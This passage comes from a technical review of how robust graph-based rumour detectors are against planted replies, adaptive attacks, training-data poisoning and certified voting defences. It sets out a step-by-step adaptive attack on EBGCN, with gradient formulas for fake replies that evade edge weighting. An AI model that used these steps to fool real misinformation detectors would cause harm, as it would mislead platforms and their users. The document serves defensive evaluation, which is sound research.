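At face value, most of the gain on Twitter comes from classifying masked trees correctly rather than from the contrastive loss. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy under attack was 8.8 points higher than the undefended detector's, and adding the loss raised the gain to 12.3 points. On Weibo the split was about even, with masked trees accounting for 10.4 of the 22.4 points. With GACL as the target, masked trees accounted for 84% of the gain on Twitter and 47% on Weibo.

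This is hard to believe given the weights in the objective. On Twitter, the classification loss on each masked tree counts for one hundred-thousandth as much as the loss on the original. Without the contrastive loss, training should be almost identical to ordinary training, yet accuracy under attack rose by nearly nine points. On Weibo, the same change lowered clean accuracy by nearly nine points. Either these runs used different settings, or results vary far more between runs than the clean accuracies suggest. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error.

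In the version with nothing masked, both "masked" copies are identical to the original, so the contrastive loss can only push different trees apart. On Twitter this version reached 87.3% under attack, just one point below the full method. Evening out the influence of posts, the idea behind SINCon, may therefore have contributed little there.

On Weibo, masking 10% of posts at each end appears to raise accuracy by 11 points over masking none. That would be good evidence for the idea, but the 76.0% may be a copying error. It matches, to four digits, the accuracy of the undefended BiGCN under attack on Twitter, and the clean accuracy beside it matches that of the undefended BiGCN on Weibo.

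Random masking lowered clean accuracy by seven or eight points, which supports the view that the choice of alteration matters. On Twitter, it also did worse under attack than no masking.

### One score for attack and defence

SINCon and HMIA-LLM use the same influence score, so SINCon trains on changes around the posts that HMIA-LLM targets. A manipulator could put replies elsewhere, and in the small tree used earlier, a fake endorsement did more damage under a doubting reply than under the source. Song and colleagues' generator learns where to attach its reply, and GAFSI uses gradients, so either would test whether SINCon also protects places it wasn't trained on.

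SINCon also trains on trees with information missing, while the attack adds information. Giving posts equal influence should limit the effect of a single well-placed reply. It offers less protection against many replies, because 50 planted posts in a tree with 50 genuine ones would have half the total influence.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and call for tests on others. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) matches published attacks to defences. It lists two kinds of defence against injected messages, but none against attacks that reuse real comments or against backdoors in propagation data. *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments* (2025) covers comments written by real users and by language models. It evaluates how these comments affect existing detectors,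 then uses adversarial training to protect the detectors.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) combine several of these ideas in *Rumor Detection with Adaptive Data Augmentation and Adversarial Training*. Their detector, ADAAT, mostly alters edges and features that it rates as unimportant, and uses adversarial training to create difficult examples for its contrastive loss. They report that attacks lowered its accuracy by 1.3% on Twitter15, 1.4% on Twitter16 and 1.2% on PHEME. Such small losses could come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, like the random accounts that barely affected DECOR on false GossipCop items.

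### Agreement between trees and agreement about edges

SINCon compares the detector's output for a tree with its output for an altered copy, while EBGCN compares two descriptions of the same edge. EBGCN's consistency loss can therefore be zero for every edge, including the planted ones, even when the planted replies flip the detector's label.

Comparing whole trees has another advantage, because the pooled vector includes the effect of the readout. If planted posts shift the average, the two vectors move apart and the loss rises, even when every planted edge has a weight of zero. The detector can then learn to give such posts features close to zero. Unlike EBGCN's edge loss, however, this method requires someone to choose the alterations, and the detector may learn nothing about attacks that nobody thought to include.

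Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning with Edge-Wise Augmentation for Rumor Detection*, put both kinds of consistency into one detector, UICL. It makes two altered versions of each tree, one with edge weights inferred in much the same way as EBGCN's and one with 20% of the edges removed at random. The training loss is

(1 − α)L_EI + αL_CL,

where L_EI is a KL divergence between two descriptions of the edges, as in EBGCN, and L_CL is a contrastive loss between trees. For the contrastive loss, UICL begins with the least similar trees as negative examples and adds more similar ones as training continues.

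On clean data, UICL scored slightly higher than GACL, with 86.8% against 86.6% on Twitter15, 90.7% against 89.6% on Twitter16 and 92.0% against 91.0% on Weibo. Liu and colleagues evaluated UICL's accuracy, each component's contribution and how early it could detect rumours, but did not test it under attack.

Two features of UICL's design might limit its protection. First, UICL uses the consistency losses only in an initial training stage without labels. It then trains on the classification loss alone, which can undo what it learned in the first stage. Second, the final classifier receives the average of all the posts' original text features alongside the graph network's output. A planted reply counts as much as any other post in that average, whatever weight UICL gives its edge.

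## How robustness should be tested, and what can be guaranteed

SINCon's good results all come from tests against one attack, HMIA-LLM. A manipulator who knew about SINCon could write different replies as part of an *adaptive attack*, which is an attack designed to beat a particular defence. Even if an adaptive attack fails, someone may later find a better one. A *certificate*, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

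### Why surviving one attack is weak evidence

In the earlier worked example of edge inference, a reply at distance d from the source post gets the edge weight σ(3 − 2d) + σ(1 − d). Suppose a planted reply matches the source in every feature except that it endorses the claim with strength d, which puts it at distance d. Its pull on the source, before the network divides by the total weight, is d times its edge weight.

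| Strength of endorsement | Edge weight | Pull on the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

An attacker who practises on BiGCN, where the edge weight doesn't depend on the text, would choose the strongest endorsement available. If its strength is 3, the attacker expects a pull of 3 but gets only 0.50 against edge inference, which therefore seems to remove most of the threat. An attacker who takes the edge weights into account would lower the reply's strength to 1.35 and get a pull of 1.33. That is still well below 3, so edge inference helps, but a test that used only the attack developed on BiGCN would greatly overstate the benefit.

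### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, measured how large this overstatement is for GNNs in general. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and attacked seven of them, which they selected before running any experiments. They used two citation networks, in which a GNN predicts each paper's topic and the attacker adds or removes citations, and compared attacks prepared on an ordinary GCN with attacks designed for each defence.

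Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the attack budget and measured robustness as the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. The adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. When the attacks targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, even though the researchers had first tuned the defences to make them more robust.

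Three of the seven resemble parts of EBGCN:

- GNNGuard weights edges by the cosine similarity of the two nodes and cuts edges below 0.1.
- RGCN represents nodes as Gaussian distributions and adds a KL loss.
- GRAND makes random altered copies of the data and trains the model to give them similar predictions.

GRAND kept some of its advantage in some settings, though less than its designers had reported. Jaccard-GCN, a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes, took about half an hour to break.

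These results don't carry over directly to fake replies. Deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard and GRAND, and most manipulators can't delete other people's replies. But the attacks changed only edges, while fake replies do most of their damage through their content. EBGCN could therefore turn out to be more or less robust than related models.

Recent tests of misinformation detectors, including those of SINCon in 2025 and PSS-TL in 2026, still fall short of this standard.

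### Pitfalls in adversarial training

Many graph benchmarks consist of one large graph in which only the labels of the test nodes are hidden, so the model sees the test nodes and their clean links during training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a model could store this clean graph and use it in place of whatever the attacker supplies, which would make it perfectly robust without having learned anything about attacks.

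They came close to this in practice. They trained a model normally and used it to guess the test nodes' labels from the clean graph. They then trained a second model, GPRGNN, on these guesses while attacking it. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had memorised the guesses. Most of the robustness that an earlier paper had attributed to adversarial training also came from guessed labels.

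User–post graphs and graphs of linked articles carry the same risk, because they contain all the items at once. This problem may have affected the retraining experiment by Zeng and colleagues. Propagation trees are safer because each item has its own graph, so a test tree can stay out of training entirely.

Another pitfall is letting the attacker change an unrealistic number of edges. On one citation network, an attacker allowed to change 5% of the edges can make 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six links. The attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, and a model trained against such attacks learned to almost ignore the graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore also limited the changes at each node, usually to half its links. Similarly, a detector trained on ten-post conversations with 50 planted replies may do best by ignoring replies altogether.

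Adversarial training did work when the test nodes were kept out of training and a new attack was made on each trained model. On the Citeseer network, an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 45.3% when the attacker could change 25% of the edges, with a limit on the changes at each node. An adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%. GPRGNN without adversarial training reached about 51% under attack, so most of the gain came from the training rather than the design of the network.

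### An adaptive test of EBGCN

A similar test of EBGCN would need three models, trained on the same trees:

- a version with all edge weights fixed at 1
- a version with edge inference but no consistency loss
- the full EBGCN

Comparing the first two would show what edge inference contributes, and comparing the last two, what the consistency loss contributes. To avoid the original paper's confusion over γ, the experimenter should check in the code that the coefficient set to zero is the one on the edge loss.

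The attack could run as follows:

1. Fix the number of planted replies per tree, for example at 1, 4 and 10, and use the same numbers for all three models.
2. Start from several texts, such as genuine replies from other trees, and try attaching each one to every post in the tree.
3. Adjust the features of the planted replies to raise J, the score of the wrong label minus the score of the correct one.
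4. Have a language model write replies with roughly these features, and keep the ones that raise J most when the detector processes the actual text.
5. Repeat the whole search for each model. Also try the replies prepared for the other two models, and count a tree as flipped if any of these attacks succeeds.

Step 3 is where the attack adapts to edge inference. For a planted reply with features x and an edge weight w, the gradient is

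dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x + (∂J/∂w)(∂w/∂x).

The first term treats the edge weight as fixed, as an attack prepared on BiGCN would. The second accounts for the change in edge weight when the text changes. In the example above, where J is the pull on the source, the first term is 0.54 at a strength of 2, which favours a stronger endorsement. The second is −1.18, so the total is −0.64 and the attacker should weaken the endorsement.

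A gradient attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The distance between two posts has no well-defined gradient when they are identical, so a search that starts from an exact copy of the parent post may get stuck. Edge weights close to zero also have gradients close to zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend replacing troublesome components during the search and restoring them for the final test. They also recommend attacks that need no gradients, such as testing every possible change one at a time.

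The experimenter could add a version of EBGCN that is given a list of the planted replies and removes all their edges, but keeps the replies in the readout. If this version still failed often, better edge weights alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

The test should cover both rumours and true posts, and it needs enough trees. A fifth of Twitter16 is about 164 trees, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if half of them flip. Rotating the test set so that each of the 818 trees is tested once would reduce this to about 3.5 points. Repeated training runs would show how much the results vary for other reasons.

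If the full EBGCN beat the version without the consistency loss only against fake replies prepared for BiGCN, the loss would offer little protection from an attacker who knew about it. There would be much better evidence that the loss protects the model if the full EBGCN still did better when the attacker searched separately for replies that fool each version.

### Why published success rates cannot be ranked

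Running every model through the same test matters because results from different papers can differ widely. The table gives GAFSI's success rates on false items as reported by Zhu and colleagues, who designed it, and by Zeng and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SI2AF.

| Detector | PolitiFact: Zhu and colleagues | PolitiFact: Zeng and colleagues | GossipCop: Zhu and colleagues | GossipCop: Zeng and colleagues |
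|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 100% | 28% | 57% | 67% |
| GAT | 70% | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 85% | 36% | 92% | 20% |
| BiGCN | 91% | 19% | 63% | 49% |

With true items included, GAFSI did worse in the later paper in 15 of 16 comparisons. In that paper, SI2AF beat GAFSI on BiGCN by 28% to 19% on false PolitiFact items. Comparing SI2AF's 28% with GAFSI's original 91% instead would make GAFSI look like by far the stronger attack.

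Several differences could contribute to the gap. Zhu and colleagues allow one fake post for every original sharer, while Zeng and colleagues set a budget of 170 accounts for PolitiFact. The original GAFSI experiment used 314 PolitiFact articles, with about 63 for training and 220 as targets. The later experiment used 581 posts, with 62 as targets, so each target changes its success rate by 1.6 percentage points.

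The attack may also have changed. Zeng and colleagues describe manipulation only as adding shares to a user–post graph. If they ran GAFSI in that form, they left out its copied text, which caused most of the damage to BiGCN in the original experiments.

Error rates before the attack also complicate the comparison. In the later paper, BiGCN misclassified 19% of all PolitiFact posts before any attack, and GAFSI's success rate on the false posts was also 19%. GAFSI may still have had some effect, because BiGCN misclassified only 10% of the false posts when shares were added at random.

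Attack success rates include mistakes the detector made before the attack, so two equally strong attacks can have different success rates. If an attack flips 40% of a detector's correct predictions and corrects none of its mistakes, its success rate is 43% when the detector's error rate before the attack was 5%, and 55% when it was 25%.

Researchers could avoid much of this by publishing the altered trees along with their code. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A detector that fails this test is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

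### Related events in the training and test data

Random splits can make a detector look robust as well as accurate. If a detector labels the Twitter15 posts about Paul Walker from his name alone, planted replies may have little effect on those labels, but the detector could be much easier to fool about an event absent from its training data.

Keeping each event entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data removes this shortcut, but the detector then gets fewer items right even before the attack. The results should therefore count only the items it originally got right.

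PHEME may be the best dataset for testing EBGCN, because the original experiments held out one event at a time. The attacker's surrogate model should also train without the held-out event, since a manipulator who acts early would have no fact-checked examples from it.

A classifier that uses only the source post would be a useful baseline, because planted replies cannot affect it. If a graph-based detector is less accurate under attack than this classifier, the platform would be better off ignoring the replies during such an attack.

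### Certificates and voting

Some certificates rely on random changes to the graph. Gosch and colleagues classified 100,000 randomly altered copies of a graph and took the most common answer for each node. If the majority is large enough, the certificate guarantees that a few changes by an attacker cannot overturn it, though there is a small probability that the certificate is wrong. On Citeseer, an ordinary GCN was correct and certified against three added edges for 2% of nodes, compared with 69% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

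*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) provides a guarantee with no such probability of error. The method divides a graph into groups, classifies each group separately with the same GNN, and takes a vote. A hash function, which converts a node's identifier into a seemingly arbitrary number, determines the group for each edge in one version of the method and for each node in the other.

In a propagation tree, a planted reply adds one node and one edge, so it affects one group in either version. This holds only if the method also removes from each group the posts that have no links in it. Otherwise, the planted reply would still enter every group's pooled average, which is the problem that edge reweighting leaves unsolved in EBGCN.

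Suppose the method divides the replies to a post into 15 groups, and 12 groups vote "rumour" while 3 vote "non-rumour". Each planted reply can change at most one vote. Four planted replies could reduce the majority to 8 against 7, and a fifth could reverse it. The label therefore cannot be changed by four or fewer planted replies, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows.

In general, if the leading label has a votes and the next has b, the guarantee covers

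(a − b − t) / 2

changes, rounded down, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the second label and 0 otherwise. Here (12 − 3) / 2 is 4.5, which rounds down to 4.

Five replies are enough only in the worst case. If they fall into groups at random, the chance that they reach five different groups that voted "rumour" is (12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / 15⁵, or about 12.5%. Even then, each reply would have to change its group's vote.

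To apply this to rumours, each group would need a copy of the source post, because otherwise most groups' votes would not take the claim into account. The hash should use the platform's permanent post identifiers. If it used each reply's position in the conversation, one early planted reply would renumber all the later ones and could move them to different groups. Genuine responses to a planted reply also count towards the limit of four, so a single provocative reply could draw enough responses to exceed it.

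### How the guarantee compares with real attack budgets

A guarantee against four replies would cover the attack by Song and colleagues, which adds only one, but most of the other attacks use far more. With an odd number of groups, a two-label vote needs at least 2k + 1 groups to guarantee a label against k replies, and with exactly 2k + 1, all of them must agree.

| Attack | Planted replies per tree | Groups needed if all agree |
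|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1 | 3 |
| HMIA-LLM | up to 50 | 101 |
| GAFSI on PolitiFact | about 130 | 261 |

An average PHEME tree has only 44 posts, so splitting it into 101 groups would leave most groups with only the source post. With 15 groups, each would have about three replies. In a conversation with only ten replies, about half of the 15 groups would have none, and their votes would depend on the source post alone until a planted reply reached them.

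Li and Wang tested graph classification on molecules and proteins, not rumours. Their method correctly classified about 60% of the test graphs and certified them against 10 changes. Across four datasets and three GNN designs, the version that assigns nodes to groups lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points on average and by six at most. Accuracy could fall further for rumours if a few informative replies, such as links to a debunking, end up in only one or two groups.

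Voting also takes longer, because the GNN has to classify every group. On a collection of program code divided into 30 groups, testing took 65 seconds instead of 2.3.

The guarantee may be more practical for user–post graphs, because the version that assigns nodes counts a new account only once, however many posts it shares. On citation and shopping networks, about 70% of nodes were correctly classified and certified against 200 changes. Wang and colleagues' attack on PolitiFact had a similar budget of 170 accounts, but results on user–post graphs could be quite different.

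*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) extends voting to explanations, so the edges listed as most important also come with a guarantee. This could help reviewers who want to know which replies led to a label.

None of these guarantees covers a detector whose training data an attacker has altered. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, address that case by training a separate classifier for each group. A reply planted in the training data then affects only one classifier. If the classifiers vote 12 to 3, the prediction for a clean test tree stays the same despite any four such replies in the whole training set, not four per tree.

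IBAttack plants roughly 600 posts on Twitter16, which would easily exceed that limit. It also changes the labels of the training trees. Every group inherits the label of its tree, so changing one label could affect all 15 classifiers.
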